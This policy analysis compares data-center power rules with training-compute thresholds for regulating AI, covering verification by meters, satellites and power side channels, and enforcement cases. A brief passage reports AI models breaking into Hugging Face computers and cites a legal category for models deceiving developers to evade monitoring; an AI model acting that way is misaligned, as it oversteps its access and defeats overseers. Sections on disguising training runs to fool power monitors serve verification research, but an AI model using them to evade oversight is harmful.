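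Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open models, and systems that recommend posts and advertisements. A facility rule can cover the data centers where this work runs, but a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations covers almost none of it.

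### How many models and sites cross each line

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, that probably took at least 10^25 operations to train, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Only two are estimated to exceed the states' threshold of 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The plausible range for Claude Opus 4 is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may fall below the states' threshold.

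The list stops around mid-2025, so the number must now be higher. At the end of 2025, SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, had the least computing power of the five leading American developers, equal to about 615,000 H100s. Even that fleet could complete 10^26 operations in less than five days, so all five developers can cross the states' threshold whenever they choose.

The count is imprecise for earlier models too. Epoch identified another 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch often estimates its training compute from its test scores, and in trials that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25. If that estimate is too low by the same factor, the model is above 10^26.

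More capable models do not always take more compute to train. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than the older GPT-4.5 because OpenAI relied more on improvements after pre-training. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, both models fell below the states' threshold, and neither would have counted as a frontier model under SB 53.

Sites are harder to count than models. Epoch AI's list of AI data centers has 96 entries, most of them in the United States. Their capacities range from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000, averaging about 200 and totaling 19.6 gigawatts of facility capacity. The listed sites have an estimated 46 percent of the AI computing power operating worldwide in early December 2026, though the share could be from 30 to 79 percent. The list leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and many below 100 megawatts, so it can't be used to count the sites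 above the 20-megawatt line in S. 4214.

An older article by SemiAnalysis described a database of more than 3,500 data centers in North America. That total is a loose upper limit because it includes many small sites and doesn't show which ones are used for AI. The number of American sites above 20 megawatts is probably well above Epoch's count and well below the SemiAnalysis total. A moratorium would require less information about most of these sites, because it applies only when someone builds or upgrades one. The quarterly reports in S. 4214 would take more work, since the Secretary of Energy would first have to find every AI data center in the country.

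A regulator enforcing a compute law at 10^26 operations deals with a small group of mostly well-known developers, while one enforcing a 20-megawatt facility rule may deal with hundreds of sites and many kinds of owners.

### Is the 20-megawatt definition too broad?

Purser argues in Asterisk that S. 4214 covers much more than its title suggests, including data centers for streaming, shopping, social media and online banking. For example, one dense rack is enough to halt the 60-megawatt streaming site, even if its owner never trains a model. Purser adds that the average voter won't distinguish between these uses either, so a bill presented as a limit on AI could become a general campaign against data centers.

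A broad trigger arguably suits a bill about local harm, because it makes no difference to the neighbors whether the servers stream films or train models. By that reasoning, S. 4214 is too narrow, because its rack and cooling conditions let some large sites go ahead. New York's order has neither condition, so it is more consistent as an environmental measure.

The reply is weaker for S. 4214, because its sponsors also defend it on safety grounds, and halting a bank's data center does nothing for safety. Ordinary servers cannot train a frontier model until someone installs suitable chips. A supporter could answer that a broad definition keeps cloud sites from switching to AI later, as the example of the existing data center suggests they might. A clause covering such conversions would address that risk directly and let the bank build.

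A drafter could also narrow the definition by raising the power threshold per rack, for example to 100 kilowatts. That would exempt most ordinary cloud sites while still covering the densest new AI racks, but it would also make the definition easier to avoid. By Epoch AI's method, a server with eight H100s needs about 10 kilowatts, so a developer could put one air-cooled server in each rack and stay below even the present 20-kilowatt threshold. The building would need more floor space and longer cables but could train the same models. Coverage under S. 4214 would then depend on the bill's undefined at-scale test.

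## Checking the figures

A meter shows how much power a data center uses but not what its chips are computing. A training-compute figure describes the computation, but it comes from the regulated company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) found that the EU AI Act and the revoked Biden order both relied on figures that developers reported themselves, without an independent technical check. The newer state laws have no such check either.

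### Meters, connection requests and permits

Utilities meter electricity to bill for it, and their meters are usually accurate to within about 1 percent. Once a building is running, its actual load is the easiest figure in either kind of bill to check, if the law gives the regulator access to the utility's records. A meter can't confirm rated capacity, because a half-empty building draws less than its maximum. A site with its own gas plant may have no utility meter, so a bill meant to cover such sites should require a meter.

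Utility records are less useful for finding undeclared AI data centers. A constant load of 10 megawatts distinguishes a data center from most commercial customers, but Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that smelters, paper mills and chip factories have similar loads. Cryptocurrency mines do too, and the United States has at least 137 of them.

A site's pattern of use over time is another clue to whether it does training or inference. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips near full power for days or months, while inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly habits. But an operator can fill the quiet hours with other jobs, which makes an inference site look about as steady as a training site.

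Before a data center opens, the regulator has only forecasts. One is the capacity that the developer requests from the utility, but these requests add up to far more than developers build. A developer may apply to several utilities for one project and accept the first offer. It may also reserve power for later phases that it never finances. If a company wants one 300-megawatt campus and applies in three places, it adds 900 megawatts to the queues, builds 300 and, at 80 percent average use, draws 240. Texas set its $100,000 study fee to discourage such speculative requests. A legislature that cites total requests as evidence of coming demand will overstate that demand.

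Permits are better evidence because they describe a particular building. Most data centers need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application lists their number and size. Forty generators of 3 megawatts each would suggest a peak load of about 120 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak load, increasingly so at the largest AI sites, so this method can underestimate the load. Some local governments don't publish permits online, and plans change after approval. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in January 2025.

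### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Nearly all the electricity that a data center uses turns into heat, so the size of its cooling equipment indicates how much power it can use. Epoch AI estimates capacity from satellite images in five steps:

1. Confirm that the building is a data center by looking for outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.
2. Identify the type of cooling, count the units and their fans, and measure the fans. This works best with images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less.
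3. Estimate the cooling capacity of each unit from statistical relationships that Epoch found in the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
4. Multiply by the number of units and divide by a "cooling overhead," because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The result is the power available for computing equipment.
5. Multiply by the peak PUE to get the power of the whole facility. Epoch assumes 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others unless it has better evidence.

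One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model estimates their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts, within 1 percent of the model's estimate. With an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1, the building would have about 191 megawatts for computing, and a peak PUE of 1.2 would bring the whole facility's power to about 230 megawatts.

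The method is not always so accurate. A cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. In practice, Epoch's estimates have fallen between 77 and 118 percent of reference values from other evidence. Epoch tuned the model partly on those same values, so errors at new sites may be larger. Epoch's analysis also suggests that its estimates of computing power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

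If an estimate of 50 megawatts had the same error, the true figure would probably lie between 36 and 70. A regulator could not tell from that estimate whether a site exceeded the threshold in New York's Executive Order 62, but would have little doubt that it did if the estimate were 200 megawatts with a similar error. A regulator can narrow the range by combining sources. For each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch had six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and it settled on 147.

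Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to the Fairwater campus, it estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Satellite images are also a good check on construction dates. For the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a researcher who had worked on Epoch's project studied a data center in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. The images did not always match the companies' announcements, and the researcher concluded that official timelines and permits are not enough on their own. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show land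 clearing and new buildings. They could help show whether a developer started construction before a moratorium took effect, which decides whether the New York legislature's bill spares the project.

Small data centers are harder to find by satellite. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single study in which an automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The American texts set their thresholds above that level, at 20 and 50 megawatts, but the EU's reporting threshold is only 500 kilowatts, so European regulators can't depend on satellites to find sites that fail to report.

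### Why water figures are incomplete

No single body collects figures on how much water data centers use. A site may buy water from a city, pump it from wells or use treated wastewater, and a different office may hold the records for each source. State permits cover only some of this water. City meter readings would supply much of the missing data, but utilities and their customers often treat them as confidential. The Dalles, Oregon, sued in 2021 to keep a newspaper from seeing how much water Google used there, and released the figures in a settlement the next year.

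AI developers disclose little about the resources their models require. Stanford (2025) lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that revealed nothing about the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in building their models. Even with a company-wide total, a town would not know how much water the local site takes in August.

A regulator with power data can estimate an upper limit on a site's water use. A 50-megawatt site running around the clock uses 1.2 million kilowatt-hours a day. If it cools entirely by evaporation, at about 1.5 liters per kilowatt-hour, it consumes about 1.8 million liters a day. Satellite images can show whether the site has cooling towers. If an operator with large towers reported only 200,000 liters a day, the regulator would have reason to ask for the water bills. The report might still be true, since some sites evaporate water only in hot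 weather.

### Two ways to calculate training compute

The European Commission's guidelines describe two common ways to calculate training compute:

- From the model's design: operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- From the hardware: operations = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

The parameters are mainly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct it. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation for them should count only those.

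Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 2 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. The first method gives 6 × (2 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Suppose also that the run took 500 H100 chips one week (604,800 seconds) at 40 percent of a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second. The second method gives 500 × 604,800 × 10^15 × 0.4, which is also about 1.2 × 10^23. Both results are just above the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a guide to which models are general-purpose.

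The two methods can agree even when the developer's token count is wrong. Engineers often calculate utilization by dividing the result of the first method by the chips' maximum output. If a developer then uses that utilization figure in the hardware method, it will just get the first method's result again. The hardware method is an independent check only if the utilization figure comes from another source.

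If a regulator has to guess the utilization, any error in the guess causes a proportional error in the compute estimate. In one of the Commission's examples, a model trains for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s. The Commission assumes 50 percent utilization and gets 6.5 × 10^23 operations, but at 40 percent the total would be about 5.3 × 10^23. Numerical precision matters even more, because an H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers is twice its peak speed with 16-bit ones.

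A regulator who knows only the number of chips and the hours they ran can still calculate the maximum number of operations. Running at peak speed for a week, the 500 chips in the example could complete about 3 × 10^23 operations at 16-bit precision and 6 × 10^23 at 8-bit. If the maximum is below a law's threshold, the regulator doesn't need to know the chips' utilization.

The first formula covers only ordinary training. A developer has to separately calculate the operations used to generate text for reinforcement learning or, in the EU, for private synthetic data. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training, because the model is not learning from the text as it generates it.

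### The margin of error and what developers disclose

Under the EU guidelines, a developer may use any method if, in its best judgment, the result is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure, and it must document its assumptions and the uncertainty. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations might have used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, slightly above the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. If the reported figure is between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side of the threshold. SB 53 specifies neither a method nor a margin, so a developer close to its threshold of 10^26 would have to decide for itself how careful to be.

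The EU's 30 percent margin for compute figures is not much smaller than the typical error in Epoch's satellite estimates. But outsiders make the satellite estimates, while only the developer can tell whether its compute figure is within the margin.

Developers have become less open about these figures. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, and listed training compute among the subjects they were most secretive about. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators and scored some of the 13 companies for the first time, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

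The index came out just before SB 53 took effect, but the law is unlikely to change much here. It covers developers based on their training compute but doesn't require them to state the amount in the reports they must publish. In their 2025 advice to California, Bommasani and colleagues recommended "trust but verify." As a first step, a legislature could require developers to give the regulator the inputs to both calculations in confidence.

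### Telling training from inference by its power use

Training and inference draw power in different patterns. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls with each cycle. Inference is less regular because users' requests arrive at random. An inspector could in principle use this difference to detect undeclared training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warned that many methods of this type looked easy to fool. Three papers from autumn 2026 provide the first detailed evidence from sensors that the operator doesn't control.

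For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to it. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the model's weights.

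The researchers then disguised the training in four ways and tested the software on each disguise after it had learned from examples of the others. It caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three disguises and 48 to 88 percent for the fourth. An extra rule raised the fourth result to at least 98 percent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different approach on the same type of chip. The software learned only what the operator's declared work looked like, from a recording of the chip's supply current, and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work that matched the declaration. If the operator secretly trains a model during the initial recording,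 the software may learn to treat training as normal and give no sign that anything is wrong, so an inspector would have to supervise the recording closely.

A false alarm every 8.8 hours is tolerable for one chip. At that rate, an inspector monitoring 100,000 chips separately would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A practical system would have to monitor a sample of chips or require matching readings from several chips before raising an alarm.

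One meter for the whole building would be simpler. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea on simulated data in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their method found at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute periods. At that rate, an honest site would cause about three false alarms a day, so they also developed a test that combines evidence over a whole day. Against the most effective disguise they found, this test caught 87 percent of runs, with false alarms at about one honest site in a thousand. In a small experiment, training with that disguise took 93 percent more computing to reach the same result.

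The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. Utilities usually record a large customer's use every 15 minutes or every hour, so a regulator would have to install new equipment. The meter would also detect only a rhythm in power use, and some legitimate work, including large batches of inference, has a similar rhythm. No one has yet compared the simulation with measurements from a real data center.

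None of the three papers tested reinforcement learning, which makes up a growing part of training. During reinforcement learning, the model generates answers for long periods, which would probably look like inference. The two experiments on real hardware also used a single chip and fairly small models, while the largest runs use tens of thousands of chips.

Even a perfect detector would show only that a site was training something, not whether the run had passed 10^26 operations. The total is hard to estimate from power data because the number of operations per kilowatt-hour depends on the chip and the numerical precision. At 16-bit precision, a Rubin chip performs a little over twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour as an H100, and both chips perform more at 8-bit precision. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the hidden computing that a given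 power record allows, and calls it an open question how tight such limits can be.

### Checking the computation with hardware

Counting operations on the chip would measure training compute directly. H100s already have counters that track operations, but NVIDIA designed them to find faults, and a determined operator could probably tamper with them. Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-based methods of oversight and concluded that secure on-chip metering still needs research and development. Ansari cites one estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. On that estimate, a program that began in January 2027 would achieve broad coverage between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

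A regulator could also require the developer to prove what it trained. The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals, along with a record of the data it used, and an inspector repeats randomly chosen parts of the run to see whether the results match. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes such a system for fine-tuning, which added 11 to 36 percent to the cost of training. If the same percentages applied to a $167 million run, the proof would cost $18 million to $60 million. Exact matching is difficult because different chips can produce slightly different results from the same calculation.

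Cloud companies' billing records already show the type of chip, the number of hours and often the power use, which is enough to calculate the maximum number of operations. Ansari rates this method as ready to use, along with physical inspection. Its main gap is that one company's records don't cover chips the developer owns or rents elsewhere. Ansari also noted in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. The autumn papers have begun to measure this, though not yet for a real data center.

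All of these methods depend on knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten consider locating them the hardest part of verifying an international agreement. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to particular owners, and perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a concealed site with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, a site at the low end of that range would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations, and one at the high end about 29.

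## Enforcing the rule

An accurate figure for a data center's load or a developer's training compute is useful only if an official can act on it. Officials can enforce a facility rule before a site opens, but they mostly enforce a training-compute rule later, through penalties for late, false or missing reports.

| Stage | Facility rule | Training-compute rule |
|---|---|---|
| Before work begins | Local boards, state agencies, utilities and grid operators can refuse approval | No approval needed; in the EU, the developer notifies the Commission |
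| While work is under way | Inspectors can visit the site, and fines can grow by the day | Employees can report dangers; the developer must report serious incidents |
| Once the building or model is in use | Agencies can refuse or revoke operating permits | States can seek penalties; the EU can also restrict or withdraw a model |

Refusing a company permission early is usually more effective than fining it later, because the company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business. But an official must be willing to refuse, and the law must allow it.

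### The Energy Department's powers in S. 4214

The Sanders bill would impose a federal halt on top of the existing local and state approvals. The U.S. Senate text lets the Secretary of Energy issue subpoenas, require written answers to questions, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance. The first three powers only gather information. An inspector could find that a company was building a 30-megawatt AI data center in violation of the halt, but the bill sets no fine, authorizes no stop-work order and gives neighbors no right to sue.

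The bill's only sanction for illegal construction is the power over permits, and its scope is uncertain. The Energy Department doesn't issue the zoning, air or water permits that a data center needs. If the clause covers only the department's own permits, such as those for power lines that cross the national border, it would affect few developers. If it covers every federal permit, a company that defied the halt might be unable to get a wetlands permit for its next site. On either reading, the clause would have little effect on a company that already holds all its permits.

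The Justice Department could probably ask a federal court to order a builder to stop, and a builder that ignored the order would be in contempt. The department would have to file a separate lawsuit for each site. The export controls would be easier to enforce. If the Commerce Department applied them through its existing export regulations, a willful violator could face up to 20 years in prison.

A drafter who wanted a moratorium to work would name an enforcing agency, set a daily penalty and bar utilities from connecting any site that violates it. The drafter should also consider letting private citizens sue, because the most important American dispute over a data center's permits reached court that way.

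### The gas turbines behind xAI's data centers

xAI, now called SpaceXAI, built its first large data center, Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines. It ran as many as 35 that the civil rights organization NAACP said had no permits, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. Tom's Hardware reports that the company allegedly relied on an exemption for portable units that stay in place for less than a year, which the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has since closed.

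The larger dispute concerns Colossus 2. The data center is in Memphis, but its turbines are about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 an xAI executive told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality about the plan. Four days later, the department replied that the turbines were "mobile sources" and needed no air permit if they stayed on their trailers and remained on the site for no more than 12 months.

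By December 2025 the site had 27 turbines with at least 495 megawatts of combined capacity, according to NAACP's *Complaint* (2026). The NAACP estimates that they could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold for a major source under federal law. A major source needs a permit before construction and must use the best available pollution controls. The NAACP argues that the mobile-source exemption is for things like cars, trains and construction equipment, which pollute while they move.

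In May 2026, when there were 46 turbines, the department told Mississippi Today that xAI did not have to notify it before adding more. By July 15 there were 69. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026) then committed xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech to add no more temporary turbines and to retire the existing ones by set dates. Both sides agreed that the company had broken no state air-permit rule. If the company breaks a condition for any turbine, that turbine loses its exemption.

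The order lists 69 turbines covered by the exemption, with an expected output of about 1,700 megawatts, more than three times the capacity in the original complaint. Eleven were due to stop in August 2026 and 16 more by the end of December. The other 42, with an output of about 1,200 megawatts, can run until various dates between March and July 2027. The state let 13 turbines stay beyond the 12-month limit because the company's permanent ones were late. Those 13 have catalytic pollution controls, but most of the others do not.

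The permanent turbines do have a permit. In March 2026 the state's permit board voted unanimously to allow 41 of them, after modeling showed that their emissions would stay within pollution standards. Mississippi Public Broadcasting explains that federal air rules require regulators to approve a project that meets those standards, even if its neighbors object. The board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10 (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

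Myers reported in *Study* (2026) that researchers using a NASA satellite estimated that the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions since February averaged about 19 times the level anticipated in the permit. The temporary turbines may explain much of the gap, because the permit's limits do not apply to them.

### The lawsuit over the turbines

The NAACP sued in federal court in April 2026 under a section of the Clean Air Act that lets citizens sue to enforce it. It wants the court to shut down the turbines until they have permits, require the best available pollution controls and impose a penalty for each day of violation, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice, one of the two groups representing the NAACP in the case.

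In June the U.S. Department of Justice moved to join the case and have it dismissed (*The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*). The department argued that shutting off the turbines would threaten national security because the data center supports military operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026).

Judge Debra Brown let the department join on October 19 but refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when federal and state governments decline to enforce the Act, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

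On October 30, Brown also denied xAI's own motion to dismiss, rejecting its arguments that its turbines were mobile, that the NAACP had no standing to sue and that citizen suits were unconstitutional, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). The ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI is liable. More than six months after suing, the NAACP was still waiting for a decision on its request for a preliminary injunction, which could stop the turbines during the case.

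The law firm Arnold & Porter says in *Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits* (2026) that the two rulings have prepared the way for an appeal that could affect citizen suits well beyond data centers. Setty's *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit* (2026) reports that the federal government asked on November 30 for permission to appeal the refusal to dismiss the case.

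Mississippi's regulators have not changed their position. A spokesperson said that the department was not a party to the case and that the order did not bind it, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI could face $6.1M in Southaven water permit fines* (2026).

The same department has been stricter about water. In July it found that MZX Tech had started construction on about 30 acres without stormwater permits, which are meant to keep debris and chemicals out of rivers. Work had apparently begun around the start of the year at one of the sites, where the company plans a $20 billion data center. The department said the company would face the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day. SpaceXAI told investors that the total could reach $6.1 million, which equals 244 days at that rate and about 0.03 percent of the planned data center's cost.

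The potential air penalties are larger but still small compared with the investment. The Clean Air Act allows up to $124,426 for each day of violation. If the court counted one violation a day from August 1, 2025, when the first turbines arrived, until December 5, 2026, the maximum would be about $61 million, or 0.3 percent of the $20 billion investment. A company racing to train models might well pay that to open a year sooner, but an order to shut down the turbines would be a much greater threat.

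The company avoided the permit requirement because one agency interpreted one exemption generously. A drafter can reduce that risk by defining "temporary" and "mobile" in the statute, limiting the total capacity of exempt equipment at a site and requiring notice before each addition. A limit of 50 megawatts would have stopped the Southaven plant at about its third or fourth turbine, depending on the turbines' size.

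### On-site power and existing sites

A data center that generates its own electricity can avoid a rule based on grid connections, but it usually needs an air permit for its power plant. New York's Executive Order 62 suspends discretionary air permits too, so on-site generation would not help a large developer there.

Many developers plan to generate their own power. Jagran's Hindi-language report *नई गवर्नर के सख्त नियमों से पहले SpaceX का बड़ा कदम* cites figures from the research firm Cleanview showing 59 such data centers in the United States, with a combined capacity of 90 gigawatts, about half of which would be in Texas. Chevron has agreed to supply Microsoft with 2.67 gigawatts of gas-fired power in Reeves County, Texas, from a plant that will not connect to the main grid, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely gets first Texas data center permit*.

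Equipment shortages will slow some of these projects. The Vanguard USA cites an Oak Ridge report that puts the wait for some large gas turbines at more than five years. A long wait also makes trailer-mounted turbines, and any exemption for temporary equipment, more attractive.

After Texas resumed normal environmental permit reviews on November 16, regulators issued air permits for three power plants, including one for SpaceX's planned $24 billion computing complex at Boca Chica. The permits let the developers start building before the legislature returns and the new governor takes office in January, according to Jagran.

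A new rule that exempts existing permit holders rewards developers who rush to get permits because they see the rule coming. Legislatures still have reasons to exempt permit holders, since a company that followed the old law may have spent a great deal on its project. They can limit the rush by setting the cutoff at the date they introduce the bill, or by requiring developers to finish construction by a fixed date.

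Existing data centers are a larger problem for a safety bill, because an owner that switches one to training may never need another permit. The legislature could make operating permits expire every few years, so that officials could set conditions at each renewal.

### Penalties and deadlines under the state compute laws

Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large frontier developer. Violations include making a false statement about catastrophic risk and failing to publish a required document, report a critical safety incident or follow the company's own safety framework. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the governor signed in 2025 would have allowed $10 million and $30 million.

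A $1 million penalty is 0.6 percent of the illustrative $167 million cost of a 10^26-operation training run, and 0.2 percent of the annual revenue at which a developer counts as "large." A state might find several violations in one episode, and a company preparing to sell shares or seeking government contracts may fear the publicity more than the fine. Even so, fines alone are unlikely to deter a developer that expects a new model to bring in billions of dollars.

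Under the Clean Air Act, the NAACP could sue even though both the state and the federal government sided with xAI. Under SB 53, if the attorney general decides not to act on a false safety report, nobody else can seek the penalty. New York's law also leaves enforcement to public officials.

The incident deadlines are short enough to be useful. A developer that discovers a critical safety incident on January 4, 2027 will have to tell New York and Illinois by January 7 and California by January 19. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California requires the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

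However, California's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

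The last category excludes behavior in a test designed to provoke it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably have been reportable only under that category. OpenAI could argue that the models had not deceived it, or that the test had provoked their behavior. A legislature that wants reports of near misses should add a category for any model that gains unauthorized access to outside computers.

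The enforcement record is still short because SB 53 has been in force for 11 months and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so the public will depend on an anonymized summary of them that the Office of Emergency Services must produce each year from 2027.

### Employees and auditors

Outsiders discovered much of what is known about the Southaven turbines. The NAACP's complaint includes an aerial photograph from October 2025 showing 18 turbines and a thermal image from the same day showing at least nine of them running. Photographs cannot reveal a hidden test result or a broken promise about model security, so enforcing a compute law depends heavily on the developer's employees.

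SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A large developer must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company and update them every month on its response. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

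These protections cover only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster and notices that the developer has understated its compute may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer for reporting a suspected violation, but it does not require the anonymous channel. New York relies on its general law, which protects employees who report a suspected violation or a substantial danger to public health or safety.

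Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. California requires developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. A good audit could check what a regulator cannot easily see, including how much compute went into each model. How useful an audit is depends on how much the company has to show the auditor.

At present, AI companies usually decide that for themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that developers typically grant private access through individual contracts and can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. It proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest, an auditor could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues say neither of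 the top two levels is feasible yet.

The proposal would give auditors access to training records, compute allocation and staff, and would have them judge the company against outside standards as well as its own policies. The outside standards matter under the state laws because each developer writes its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass an audit that checked only whether it had followed that framework.

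An auditor paid by the company it reviews has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of financial ties, limits on shopping for a favorable auditor and research into other ways to pay. They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks as a model changes. An annual audit works better for a company's security and management practices than for a model that the company updates every month.

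### The EU AI Office

The European Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states, and it exercises them through its AI Office. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, order access to a model for testing and appoint independent experts to carry out the tests. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model.

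The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. Developers can be fined for refusing access or giving false information as well as for breaking their main duties. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

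A voluntary code of practice adds precise deadlines to the AI Act's general duty to report serious incidents. The deadline for an initial report ranges from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to a person's health. The EU's whistleblower rules now also protect people who report violations of the Act.

These powers mainly concern models on the market. Developers must notify the Commission of a large training run, so it learns of the run early and can act sooner than an American state can. But the Act does not make developers wait for an answer, so the Commission cannot act as early as a zoning board.

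### Reach beyond the border

A facility rule covers every qualifying site, but only within the government's territory. The Southaven dispute shows that this limit can cause problems even over one mile. Tennessee could regulate the Colossus 2 building but not the turbines that power it, although the NAACP says their pollution reaches Tennessee residents. A Mississippi moratorium on data centers might also miss the turbines, because the power plant contains no servers. A federal law could cover both sides of the border, and S. 4214 might treat the turbines as part of the data center because it includes equipment on "connected sites."

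A compute rule can instead apply to the developer wherever it trains its models, as New York's does, within constitutional limits. New York's practical power to enforce its rule comes from the developer's offices, customers and income in the state. A foreign developer that gives its model's weights away online and has no assets in the United States could ignore a New York fine, and New Yorkers could still download the model.

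The EU deals with part of this problem by requiring most developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they put a general-purpose model on its market. The Commission then has someone to question, and a developer that refuses to cooperate risks losing access to European customers. That risk matters little to a developer that never planned to sell in Europe.

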